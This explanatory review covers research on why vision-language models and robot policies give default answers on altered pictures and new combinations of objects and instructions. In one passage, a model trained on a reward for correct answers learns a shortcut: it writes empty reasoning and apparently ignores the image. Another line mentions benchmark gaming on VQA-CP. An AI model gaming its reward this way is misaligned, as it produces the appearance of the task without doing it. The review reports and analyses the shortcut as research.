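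Counting ability still matters, since accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69% when the true count was two to 20% when it was seven or more. Missing parts were apparently easier to overlook than extra ones. The models gave the usual count about two-thirds of the time when the researchers had removed a part, compared with 22% to 36% when they had added parts.

The comparison between people and models slightly favors people. Each human score is a majority vote among 25 annotators, which removes individual mistakes. The annotators had also passed a ten-picture trial in which six pictures were altered, so they knew that unusual counts might come up. The models had no such warning. When Alzahrani and colleagues told them that some images were altered and that they should count only what they saw, their average on altered pictures rose by only 4.3 points, to 53.8%, so the lack of a warning can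 explain only a small part of the gap.

The main scores come from models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. When the researchers switched it on for two sizes of Qwen3.5 and two of Gemma 4, accuracy on altered pictures rose by an average of 3.8 points. They didn't report results with reasoning on for GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5, both released in mid-2026, so the scores may understate what those two models can do. In the 2025 study, accuracy on a subset of the questions rose to about 40% as the models reasoned for longer, then declined. Models may reason longest about the pictures that are hardest for them, so the decline doesn't show that long reasoning reduces accuracy.

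The 2025 and 2026 tests use different pictures and different kinds of question, so the rise from 17% to 49.5% does not show progress.

### What sets off the usual answer

The models might answer "two" because the question contains the word "parrot". To test this, Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the names with general terms, so that "How many legs does this parrot have?" became a question about "this animal". Neither accuracy nor the share of usual answers changed much, so the models must have got the usual count by recognizing the parrot in the picture. Unlike FiLM's default, an object default therefore doesn't need a specific noun in the question.

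In the 2025 study, adding the subject's name to the altered picture, such as "Adidas" on the four-striped logo, lowered accuracy by a further two to six points.

If recognizing an object triggers a model's default answer, making the object harder to recognize should weaken that default. Alzahrani and colleagues kept the counted parts sharp and blurred everything else, which raised accuracy by 4.3 points. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, masking out the background raised accuracy by 21 points. The gain from blurring may be smaller because a model can still recognize a bird from a sharp leg or feather.

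Alzahrani and colleagues also looked inside some of the models. A vision-language model divides a picture into patches and represents each patch and each piece of text as a list of numbers called a token. In each of the model's layers, a mechanism called attention gives every token a set of weights that determine how much information it receives from each of the others. The researchers measured how much weight the last token, from which the model produces its answer, gave to the patches showing the parts to count. That weight was higher when the answer was correct than when it was wrong, by 35% in Qwen3-VL 8B and 20% in Gemma 3 4B.

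This comparison can't show that low attention causes the errors, because some pictures may make the parts easier to notice, which would raise both attention and accuracy. To test whether it does, the researchers doubled or tripled the attention weights on the relevant patches in a small share of the model's attention components, then rescaled all the weights to add up to one. In some versions they also blocked the rest of the picture. All 14 downloadable models improved, by 3.3 points on average.

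That is a small part of the 42-point drop between ordinary and altered pictures. The estimate is also optimistic, because the researchers tried 12 settings for each model and reported the best, and the method requires someone to mark the relevant parts of the picture first. The models apparently had some visual evidence they weren't using, but most of their errors remained.

### Inside a model that sees a blue banana

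A model that calls a blue banana yellow may have failed to detect the blue, or it may have detected it and still answered "yellow". *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* tested ten models, all older than those in CounterCount, to find out which happens. Seven were small: LLaVA-v1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL, InternVL2, BLIP-2 and DeepSeek Janus-Pro. The other three were larger versions of these, with 13, 26 and 72 billion parameters. The main test used 493 pictures of objects in unusual colors.

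After its last layer, a model of this kind converts its final token into a score for every word it might produce next. The researchers used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the same conversion after each earlier layer, as if the model had to answer at that point. For the banana, they compared the scores of "blue" and "yellow". On average, "blue" began to score consistently higher between 36% and 71% of the way through the layers, depending on the model.

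By the last layer, the visible color outscored the usual one for 58% of the pictures in the small InternVL2, the lowest figure, and for 96% in LLaVA-OneVision and the largest Qwen2-VL. Size helped the models that had started low:

| Model family | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | 58% (8B) | 87% (26B) |
| Qwen2-VL | 75% (7B) | 96% (72B) |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 91% (7B) | 91% (13B) |

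These percentages compare only two words out of a whole vocabulary, so they aren't accuracies. In a later experiment with 293 of the pictures, the small InternVL2 named the right color 83.6% of the time, far above the 58% from the two-word comparison. One possible reason is that a model may begin its answer with a word such as "The", in which case the color scores at that point are a poor guide to the color it eventually names.

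To test whether the models' internal numbers contained information about the color, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from those numbers. They evaluated it by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe scored at least 0.86 in each of the seven small models about a tenth of the way through the layers, and about 0.99 by the middle.

The probe was also almost equally confident whether the model answered with the visible color or the usual one. As a cruder check, the researchers measured how far each model's internal numbers for a blue banana were from those for a yellow one. In all ten models, the distance was similar for right and wrong answers.

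This is good evidence that the models at least sometimes encode the color, but weaker evidence that they could have used it, because a probe can detect information that doesn't affect a model's answer. The researchers also acknowledge that their measures may partly reflect other features that correlate with the color.

They found that the gap between the two words' scores at the last layer predicted success across models much better than the strength of the internal color signal did. This is almost true by definition, because they counted a success whenever the visible color had the higher score at that layer.

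### Replacing the internal states

Next, the researchers changed the models' internal numbers directly. They ran a model on an ordinary yellow banana and saved all the tokens at one layer. Then they ran it on the blue banana and replaced the tokens at that layer with the saved ones. In the nine models they tested this way, with 100 pictures each, 60% to 84% of the answers changed from the visible color to the usual one. None changed in the other direction.

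These figures are less impressive than they sound. Each layer works only from the tokens it receives from the previous layer, so replacing all of them makes the rest of the network behave almost as if the picture had shown a yellow banana. "Yellow" is then the correct answer for the picture whose tokens the model received. The experiment shows how to turn a right answer into a wrong one, but it couldn't have shown how to turn a wrong answer into a right one.

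Replacing only the image tokens changed 51% to 84% of answers from the visible color to the object's usual color. Replacing only the text tokens changed at most 2%, and replacing only the last token, the standard method for studying facts stored in language models, changed at most 1%. So the information that determined the color was still spread across the image patches well into the network.

The researchers tried to correct wrong answers, with modest results. They took the average difference between a model's internal numbers for altered and ordinary pictures, and added a multiple of it to every token at an early layer. At the best layer, this raised accuracy by 1.4 points in LLaVA-v1.5 and 3.4 points in both InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL. A more selective version gained at most 3.8 points. If the color is available inside these models, getting them to use it is harder than the probe results suggest.

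The researchers also used 727 pictures that reversed the usual size relation between two objects, and asked which object was bigger. They trust these results less because of the 48% to 54% agreement mentioned earlier, when "bigger" was changed to "smaller". Agreement would be close to 0% or 100% if a model either understood both words and always switched objects, or ignored the change and always named the same one. A figure near 50% therefore suggests inconsistent answers or a mixture of these behaviors, and doesn't establish that the models were matching keywords.

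### Evidence against the usual explanation

In *When Visual Signals Mislead*, Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026) studied cases where a model recognizes an object but gives it a property it doesn't have, such as calling a denim jacket leather. They found that, overall, the model's expectations from language barely predicted these errors, which seems to contradict the evidence above.

The researchers tested three small models, Qwen2.5-VL 3B, InternVL3.5 4B and LLaVA-1.5 7B, on ordinary photographs. Each question had the form "Is the jacket leather?", and the analysis covered 3,597 questions per model whose correct answer was "no". For each question, they subtracted the model's score for "no" from its score for "yes", once with the photograph and once with a blank gray image. They called the difference with the photograph the visual signal and treated the difference with the gray image as the language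 prior, meaning what the model would expect from the words alone.

The visual signal's correlation with wrong answers was between 0.76 and 0.84, while the language prior's was between 0.07 and 0.18. The prior alone predicted whether the model would be wrong with at most 59% accuracy, compared with 58% for always predicting the more common outcome.

The low correlation for the blank image is the more important finding. The first correlation is much less informative, because the visual signal would correlate with the errors whatever caused them. A model answers "yes" when "yes" outscores "no", so the visual signal is the model's own answer expressed as a number. It may also include the effect of an object default, since recognizing the jacket in the photograph could itself raise the score for a usual material.

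That finding can be true alongside the results on altered pictures, because the studies measure different things:

| Study | Pictures | Question | Sign of a default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Altered so that the usual count is wrong | How many? | The model gives the usual count |
| *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* | Altered so that the usual color is wrong | What color? | The usual color outscores the visible one |
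| Zhang and colleagues | Ordinary photographs | Does it have this property? | "Yes" outscores "no" when the image is blank |

Objects in ordinary photographs usually have their typical properties, so what the model remembers about an object seldom conflicts with the image. A blank image also gives the model no object to recognize. If the usual answer comes mainly from recognizing the object, as the test with "parrot" and "animal" suggests, a test with a blank image would miss most of the effect. Most likely, object defaults cause many errors on unusual pictures and a much smaller share of errors on ordinary ones.

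Zhang and colleagues allow that language expectations may sometimes matter. When they compared words instead of individual questions, color words with a stronger prior tended to produce more false "yes" answers, with a correlation of 0.42. For material words, the correlation was 0.03.

They also subtracted a multiple of the blank-image score from the ordinary score before choosing the answer. This mostly made the models say "no" more often, including when "yes" was right. False "yes" answers about color fell by 12 to 17 points, but overall accuracy rose by only one to three points, so the drop is weak evidence that the prior caused those errors.

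Errors about materials had other causes. For "steel", 18 of the 20 false answers that the researchers inspected in one model concerned objects that looked metallic, so the errors came mostly from the labels. For "rubber", "paper" and "leather", the errors were genuine. In Qwen2.5-VL 3B, the signal for such words was clear in the middle layers and became unreliable in the last few. A classifier trained on the numbers at layer 28 of 36 made fewer false "yes" errors than the model itself. As with the blue bananas, the model seems to lose or fail to use information it had earlier, but here the blank-image prior gives no evidence that a usual answer overrode that information.

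### Examples in the prompt

If a model can count legs but answers from memory, a few worked examples might make it count. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* by putting up to 32 pictures with correct answers in the prompt before the question. The examples don't change the model's weights, so any immediate improvement must come from abilities it already has.

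Their five tasks were to count an animal's legs, name its color, name the shape of a traffic sign, say which way an object faces, and say where one object is relative to another. The main test had 650 ordinary pictures and 510 altered ones, such as a picture of a diamond-shaped stop sign. Where possible, the examples had equal numbers of ordinary and altered pictures and of each possible answer, so a model couldn't do well just by copying the most common answer.

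The table shows accuracy over both kinds of picture for one model of about 30 billion parameters from each of five families:

| Model | No examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 69.9% | 79.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 49.1% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 44.1% | 74.5% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 52.4% | 70.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 75.2% | 86.6% |

Examples also teach the expected form of answer, so these gains alone don't show that the models overcame a default. Separate scores for altered and ordinary pictures are better evidence, because both should have risen by similar amounts if the examples had only taught the form of the answer. In the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, 16 examples raised accuracy by 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 points on ordinary ones. In Qwen3-VL 32B, accuracy rose by 15.1 points on altered pictures and fell by 1.6 points on ordinary ones.

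Another possibility is that the models learned to avoid the usual answer, much as some methods gamed VQA-CP by favoring rare answers. That would raise accuracy on altered pictures and lower it on ordinary ones. This may have happened to some extent in counting, where Qwen3-VL 32B gained 32.6 points on altered pictures but lost 7 on ordinary ones. But avoiding the usual count can't explain most of the gain, because the loss would have been much larger. On the other four tasks, the two largest models lost at most four points on ordinary pictures.

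The 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL had smaller gains than the larger models, and those gains were less concentrated on altered pictures. With 16 examples, the 8B version got 11.5 points worse at judging which way objects faced in altered pictures. Small models also did about as well when the researchers shuffled the answers in the examples, so they can't have been learning much from those answers.

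In the direction task, relying on object defaults led to below-chance accuracy on altered pictures. The researchers replaced the picture with a short caption naming the object, such as "A girl carrying an umbrella", and asked Qwen3-VL 32B which way it faced. Random guessing among the six possible answers would score 16.7%. The model scored 42.1% when the missing picture was an ordinary one and 2.7% when it was an altered one, because it guessed the common directions and the altered pictures showed objects facing up or down.

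To find out what the examples changed, Wang and colleagues sorted image patches by the word that the model's internal representation of each patch most resembled. In a picture of a three-legged peacock, some patches resembled "peacock" and others "leg". With 16 examples in the prompt, the models gave less attention to patches of the "peacock" kind and more to those of the "leg" kind.

The researchers then removed the examples and blocked the "peacock" patches. Counting accuracy rose by 14.2 points in Qwen3-VL 32B and 17.9 points in Gemma 4 31B. Accuracy also rose on the other four tasks, and in every case by more than when they blocked the same number of random patches. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that recognizing the object causes some of the errors. Unlike the yellow banana experiment, blocking these patches improved the models' answers without giving them information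 from another picture.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* found little benefit from examples. Wang and colleagues think this was because it used too few examples and their answers varied too little. In their own tests, the larger models kept improving between 16 and 32 examples, which fits this explanation, but the two studies also used different models and pictures.

Examples can't give a model an ability it lacks. On altered animals, they helped less when the animal had four or five legs than when it had fewer. Wang and colleagues also tried 450 pictures that each showed 8 to 16 plain shapes, so there was no usual answer to overcome. The effect of examples varied with the number of shapes, and for some numbers, including 10 and 15, accuracy was lower with examples than without.

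## Whether pretrained models and robot policies handle new combinations

Some large pretrained models combine familiar words more freely than FiLM, perhaps because their training data, unlike FiLM's, paired "small" and "circle" with many other words. Others still ignore any part of the input that they didn't need during training.

### Which color goes with which shape

CLIP has two separate networks, called encoders. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for a text. CLIP scores how well a picture and a text match by measuring how close their embeddings are to pointing in the same direction. Training raised each picture's score with its own caption and lowered its scores with other captions.

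Such a model has to work out which properties belong to which object, a task called the binding problem. A picture of a red cube and a blue ball contains the same colors and shapes as a picture of a blue cube and a red ball. A model that treats a scene as an unordered collection of properties, often called a bag of words, can't tell the two pictures apart.

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, had CLIP match pictures of two objects to either a correct caption or one with the objects' properties swapped. On three sets of computer-generated pictures, CLIP chose the correct caption 56%, 51% and 50% of the time. FiLM scored far below chance, but CLIP scored near it because a bag-of-words model gives both captions about the same score.

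CLIP could do well in training without using word order much, because word order was about as redundant for it as the adjective was for FiLM. The other captions in web data usually describe different things, so the words alone are nearly always enough to find the right caption.

Koishigarina and colleagues then checked whether each encoder had the information by itself. They left CLIP unchanged and trained probes on its embeddings. One probe, for example, predicted the color of the cube from the embedding of the whole scene. On test scenes, the probes' accuracy was 95% to 99% for pictures and at least 99% for texts.

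The paper compares these figures with random guessing, at 12% or 25%, but that baseline is too low. A probe that could identify the two colors present, but not which one belonged to the cube, would be right about half the time. In a stricter comparison, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to recognize properties without linking them to objects. Probes on those encoders scored 66% for pictures and 85% for texts, so CLIP still leads, but by much less than the comparison with guessing suggests.

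A search task supports the same conclusion for pictures. The probe had to detect a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, so neither color nor shape alone distinguishes the target. It was more than 80% accurate with up to 35 objects, while CLIP's own matching of pictures to captions stayed at chance.

If both encoders have the information, the loss must occur when CLIP compares their embeddings. Koishigarina and colleagues tested this by multiplying every text embedding by a single matrix before the comparison. They trained the matrix on pictures with correct and swapped captions, without changing either encoder. Accuracy on test scenes rose from 58% to 95% for CLEVR's shapes, and from 50% to 94% on the hardest set. The swapped captions are counterexamples to treating a caption as a bag of words, much as "small circle" was a counterexample to FiLM's default.

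The matrix helped less on photographs, raising accuracy at matching properties to objects from 63% to 69% on one benchmark. Retraining the encoders raised it only to 71%, so the problem the matrix corrects isn't the only one limiting CLIP there.

### Objects the model has not seen

The test scenes that the paper calls unseen compositions can only have been new pairs of colored objects, so the probes didn't have to recognize new pairings of color and shape. A probe for cubes that had never had "red" as the right answer in training would hardly ever give it, for the same reason that Abramov's classifiers scored zero on withheld labels.

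Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) found in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* that CLIP's embedding of a two-object scene is close to the sum of two lists of numbers, one for each object. When they subtracted one object's list and added another's, the result almost perfectly matched CLIP's embedding of the edited scene. This explains why the probes succeeded, since each combination, such as "red cube", has its own list.

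They then asked whether the list for "red cube" could be worked out from what CLIP does with other red things and other cubes. They trained small networks to predict CLIP's embeddings from the colors and shapes in a scene, withholding some objects from training. Once training covered more than 30% of the objects, the predictions for scenes of withheld objects identified individual properties more than 80% of the time. For CLIP's picture embeddings, the predictions never identified whole objects more than 20% of the time. Larger networks and two other prediction methods did no better.

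CLIP therefore seems to have learned its objects more or less one at a time. Without a common rule, nothing makes the two encoders produce matching embeddings for an object that is new to both. But the 20% measures how well other networks could predict CLIP's embeddings, and CLIP itself has presumably seen red cubes. So Uselis and colleagues say only that the lack of a simple rule may explain CLIP's failures.

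The design of CLIP doesn't make such a rule impossible. Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of small transformers from scratch on artificial scenes with one or two objects, then tested them on scenes made up entirely of withheld objects. Here is roughly how much of the range of objects training had to cover before the models could recognize new ones:

| Possible objects | Share needed in training | Number of objects this represents |
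|---|---|---|
| 400 | about 50% | about 200 |
| 2,500 | about 30% | about 750 |
| 125,000 | 30% to 40% | 37,500 to 50,000 |

With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share of them seen in training rose from 30% to 40%. When there were more possible objects, the required share was smaller, but the required number of objects was larger. Even in the smallest setting, with 20 values for each of two properties, each value occurred with about ten partners in training, while each of FiLM's nouns occurred with one.

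The successful models had learned to combine properties in a way that simple addition can't. Suppose red is 1, blue is 2, cube is 3 and ball is 5. Adding all four numbers gives 11 for both a scene with a red cube and a blue ball and a scene with a blue cube and a red ball. Multiplying each object's two numbers before adding gives 1 × 3 + 2 × 5 = 13 for the first scene and 2 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 11 for the second.

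The same principle applies to real embeddings, which contain hundreds of numbers. Across about 500 trained models, those that recognized new objects best also had embeddings that fitted a formula with such products. The formula could predict the individual properties in CLIP's embeddings but almost none of the whole objects.

### Rewarding only the final answer

CLIP only matches pictures with text. Newer vision-language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often train this ability with reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a question, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the responses with higher rewards more likely.

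In *Visionary-R1*, Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained the three-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL 3B on roughly 273,000 questions about pictures, charts and documents. The basic version of the training gave one reward for a correct answer and another for writing some reasoning before it. The model learned to write short, uninformative reasoning that was enough for easy training questions but failed on harder ones. Xia and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut in which the model ignores the picture and answers from patterns in the question.

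Training rewards a right answer regardless of how the model reached it. If the wording of a question gives the answer away, training doesn't favor responses that use the picture. But short reasoning is only weak evidence that this happened, because a model can use a picture without describing it. Testing the trained model without the pictures would be a more direct check. The basic version also did slightly better than the original model on the benchmarks, so the shortcut limited the benefit of training but didn't cancel it.

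Their remedy makes the model describe the picture first. The language part of the same model then tries to answer the question from that description alone, and the description earns a reward if it succeeds. The total reward for a response is:

R = accuracy reward + format reward + 0.1 × description reward

Each of these rewards is either 0 or 1. The description reward matters despite its weight of only 0.1, because training compares each response with the seven others to the same question, subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose all eight responses are right and correctly formatted, but only four have useful descriptions. Those four earn 2.1 and the others earn 2.0, which the adjustment turns into +1 and −1. On an easy question that the model always gets right, training therefore rewards only the description.

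This doesn't fully fix the problem, which came from questions that give away the answer on their own. The language part can still answer those questions with any description, so a useless description also earns the reward.

Xia and colleagues report that the resulting model, Visionary-R1, wrote longer reasoning and beat GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all released in 2024, on several benchmarks. The researchers also gradually relaxed a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behavior, and relaxing it encourages longer responses by itself. The benchmarks cover mathematics, charts and general questions about pictures, but they don't withhold combinations, so higher scores on them aren't evidence that the model can handle new ones.

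### Robots that follow the scene

Vision-language-action models control robots by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually start with a pretrained vision-language model and train it further on demonstrations in which a person guides the robot through each task.

If each scene in the demonstrations goes with one task, the robot can choose the right action from the scene without using the instruction. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this by removing or changing the instructions given to three models. The models had already been trained on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. The first two columns of results are for the original tasks, and the last two are for new instructions in familiar kinds of scene.

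| Model | Success with the usual instruction | Success with no instruction | New instruction: does the new task | New instruction: does the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

In one group of LIBERO tasks, all ten tasks take place in the same scene. Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on 10.0% of those tasks and π0.5 on 10.2%, about what a robot would score if it did one of the ten regardless of which one was being tested. The high scores without instructions came from the other groups, because the scene there usually identifies the task.

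The low scores on new tasks have more than one cause. Some of the new instructions named objects that the robots had never handled in training, so a robot could have failed because it lacked the skill. How often the robots did the old task instead is better evidence of a default.

Fang and colleagues also removed the old task's object from some scenes and repeated the new instructions. Average success rose from 20% to 40%. The robots could therefore do some of the tasks they had failed by going for the familiar object, although the less crowded scenes may also have made the tasks a little easier.

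Fang and colleagues tried to strengthen the effect of the instruction without retraining the model. Their method predicts a movement twice, with and without the instruction, and exaggerates the difference:

movement = without + ω × (with − without)

Suppose the robot would move 10 cm to the left without an instruction and 8 cm to the left with one. If ω is 3, the result is 10 + 3 × (8 − 10) = 4 cm to the left. If the instruction doesn't change the prediction, the method has no effect. This may be why the method raised OpenVLA-OFT's success on new tasks only from 0.4% to 2.1%, even with a separately trained model for the prediction without the instruction. The same version raised π0.5's success from 13.2% to 21.7%.

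One common way to get predictions both with and without the instruction from a single model is to delete the instruction from some of the training examples. With π0.5, this lowered success on one group of new tasks from 24.4% to 3.7%, and the robot did the old task 86.5% of the time. The deletions had apparently trained the model to act without the instruction.

A few extra demonstrations helped more. On a real robot, Fang and colleagues used 20 demonstrations of the main task in each scene and zero, one or two demonstrations of each alternative task. They tested four alternative tasks with ten trials each. π0.5 succeeded in 3 of the 40 trials with no extra demonstrations, 8 with one per task and 22 with two. Adding their method to the two-demonstration model raised the total to 30. The extra demonstrations are counterexamples to the rule of always doing the scene's main task, and as with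 FiLM, a small number had a large effect.

### One scene with several instructions

Some of those new tasks involved unfamiliar objects. *Same Scene, Different Task* (Yang, Na and colleagues, 2026) is much closer to the experiment with "big" and "small". Its simulated scenes contain four cubes and four plates in the same four colors. The demonstrations covered only matching pairs, such as the yellow cube on the yellow plate. The test used the 12 other pairs, such as the yellow cube on the green plate.

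The cube's color predicted the plate in every demonstration, as the noun had predicted the adjective in every sentence. After ordinary training, π0.5 succeeded on 100% of the matching pairs and 8.4% of the new ones. A robot that picked up the right cube and chose a plate at random would succeed about 25% of the time, so the 8.4% suggests that π0.5 was following a default rather than guessing.

The new pairs also required different movements, because each cube started in the same quarter of the table as its matching plate. This probably explains little of the drop, since another training method reached 84.2% from the same demonstrations.

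Yang and colleagues also tested models that other teams had trained on LIBERO, to see what robots do when they fail. They recombined familiar objects and targets into five new tasks, such as putting the wine bottle on the stove.

| Model | Instructed task | Old task with the same object | Old task with the same target | Another old task | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 2.9% | 9.6% | 48.8% | 0.5% | 38.1% |
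| π0.5 | 50.9% | 38.4% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| π0-FAST | 19.5% | 41.9% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 33.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 2.0% | 39.3% | 25.5% | 1.9% | 31.3% |

When told to put the wine bottle on the stove, π0.5 picked it up and put it on the rack, as it had in training. This closely resembles a per-noun default, where "wine bottle" selected the rack just as "circle" selected the check for big. But π0 mostly made the opposite error, choosing the right target but the wrong object. The "none" column includes runs in which the robot never grasped anything, so not every failure comes from a default.

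The π0.5 result is also the best sign that these robots can recombine what they have learned, since the model succeeded about half the time on the new tasks. Its success rate ranged from 22% for putting the cream cheese on the stove to 79% for putting it on top of the cabinet, so the average is a poor guide to any particular pair of object and location.

The training method that reached 84.2%, called CRAFT, pairs one scene with several instructions. Changing the instruction is easy, but nobody has demonstrated the right movement for the new pair. CRAFT borrows it from another demonstration. It works like this when the robot is holding the yellow cube:

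1. The program keeps the picture but changes "yellow plate" to "green plate" in the instruction.
2. The model condenses the picture and the new instruction into a set of numbers that should represent the current step, "place on the green plate".
3. The program finds a moment in another demonstration when the robot was placing something, in this case the green cube, on the green plate.
4. The model predicts a movement from the numbers in step 2 and the picture from that other demonstration.
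5. Training compares the prediction with the movement the robot actually made there.

The prediction can be right only if the numbers from step 2 represent the green plate, so the changed word now affects the training error. CRAFT also uses instructions that change only a later step. For example, while the robot is still reaching for the yellow cube, naming a different plate in the instruction shouldn't alter the movement.

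These are the success rates on new combinations. The three-step tasks add pressing a red or blue button.

| Model | Two steps, ordinary training | Two steps, CRAFT | Three steps, ordinary training | Three steps, CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 8.4% | 84.2% | 0.7% | 62.6% |
| π0 | 2.8% | 64.3% | 0.3% | 40.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.1% | 72.1% | 1.1% | 31.9% |

Success on the familiar combinations stayed at 94% or higher. On a real robot with cubes and plates, CRAFT raised π0.5's success on new pairs from 9 to 43 out of 60 trials.

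Both kinds of changed instruction were necessary. With only instructions that change a later step, π0.5 stayed below 1% on new pairs. In the two-step task, these instructions apply only while the robot is picking up the cube, so it can't learn from them where to put the cube down. With only instructions that change the current step, π0.5 reached 14.7%.

The simulated scores are somewhat optimistic because Yang and colleagues saved several versions of each model during training and reported the one that did best on the new combinations, using the same runs to choose the version and to score it. They did this for ordinary training too, and the differences are far too large for selection to explain.

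More importantly, the test pairs in CRAFT's two-step task were not entirely new to the robot. CRAFT's changed instructions must name pairs missing from the demonstrations, and in this task those are the same 12 pairs used in the test. The robot's training therefore included the test instructions, but no demonstrations of them. Like FiLM after training on "small circle", the robot had learned from counterexamples.

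When Yang and colleagues used LoRA to adjust π0.5's vision-language component only slightly, its success rate on new pairs was 46.3%, compared with 8.4% after ordinary training. Ordinary training may have overwritten an ability to follow instructions that the model already had from pretraining. But with LoRA, the success rates of π0 and GR00T N1.7 were still below 3%.

### New nouns and new pairs that models handle well

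Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, found that vision-language models can use a new noun in ways they haven't seen. They taught the made-up words "wug" and "wugs" to the two- and four-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL. The captions were identical except that they used "wug" for pictures of one imaginary creature and "wugs" for pictures of several. Each word was a single new symbol to the model, so the model couldn't use the final "s" to tell that "wugs" was plural.

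The test was whether the models gave "The tiny wug jumps" a higher probability than "The tiny wug jump", and the reverse for "wugs". No training caption had shown which verb form went with either word. Both models chose the right form more often than chance, even with up to three other nouns between the subject and the verb. Their accuracy was lower than with real nouns and fell as the number of intervening nouns rose.

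The models had to choose the form of a verb based on the number of creatures in a picture, so they can't have copied a familiar pair of words. They succeeded after only 15 training examples for each word. By contrast, Cacioli's small language models couldn't link a new noun to its shape after seeing an example.

The Qwen models learned most of what they needed in pretraining. Studdiford and Misra changed only the embeddings of the two new words, so the models already had the rule for verbs. During training, the embedding of "wug" moved toward those of real singular nouns, and that of "wugs" toward those of plural ones. Both models use the same embedding to read a word and to produce it, so learning to write "wugs" under a picture of several creatures changed how they read "wugs" in a sentence. Models with separate embeddings for reading and writing might not transfer what they learn from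 writing a word to reading it so easily.

Like the test that four-year-olds passed with "tall" and "short", this task used a new noun, so the models had no default to overcome.

Older work on text-only models is closer to the adjective problem. *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (Ross, Davidson and Kim, 2024) tested language models with questions such as whether a fake watch is still a watch. It used 798 adjective-noun pairs, of which 180 never occur in C4, a large collection of web text. The models' developers hadn't disclosed their training data, so the study used C4 as a substitute, and some of the 180 pairs may not have been new to the models. The models included Llama 2, Llama 3, Mixtral and Qwen 2, and nearly all of them did as well on the pairs absent from C4 as on common ones.

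The main test is less demanding than it looks, because the researchers accepted any answer close to the average human rating and people disagreed widely about many pairs. A crude rule that ignored the noun, answering "definitely yes" for adjectives like "useful" and "unsure" for adjectives like "fake", beat every model except the largest Llama 3. A default based on the adjective alone could therefore have produced most of the good scores on both new and common pairs.

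A second test gave each pair two short contexts that called for opposite answers. For example, a fake crowd might still count as a crowd if it consists of paid actors, but less so if it consists of painted dummies. A model that gives one fixed answer per adjective can't do well on this test, and the best models performed about as well as people. Again, nearly all the models did as well on new pairs as on common ones, but only six of the 28 pairs were absent from C4.

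The contexts may also have made the adjective unnecessary, since a reader who knows that the figures are painted dummies doesn't need the word "fake" to decide whether they are a crowd. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have answered without combining the meanings of the two words. They make a better case that the models hadn't memorized an answer for each pair.

None of these studies repeats the original split with "big" and "small" on a current model. The closest equivalent is the work with cubes and plates, which suggests that pretraining doesn't prevent a default from forming when later training pairs every word with a single partner. A direct test would measure how a model such as Qwen3-VL does on the sentences about small circles and big squares before and after training on the 8,000 original items. If it did well before and fell far below chance after, the narrow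 training would have created the default in a model that previously handled both words correctly.
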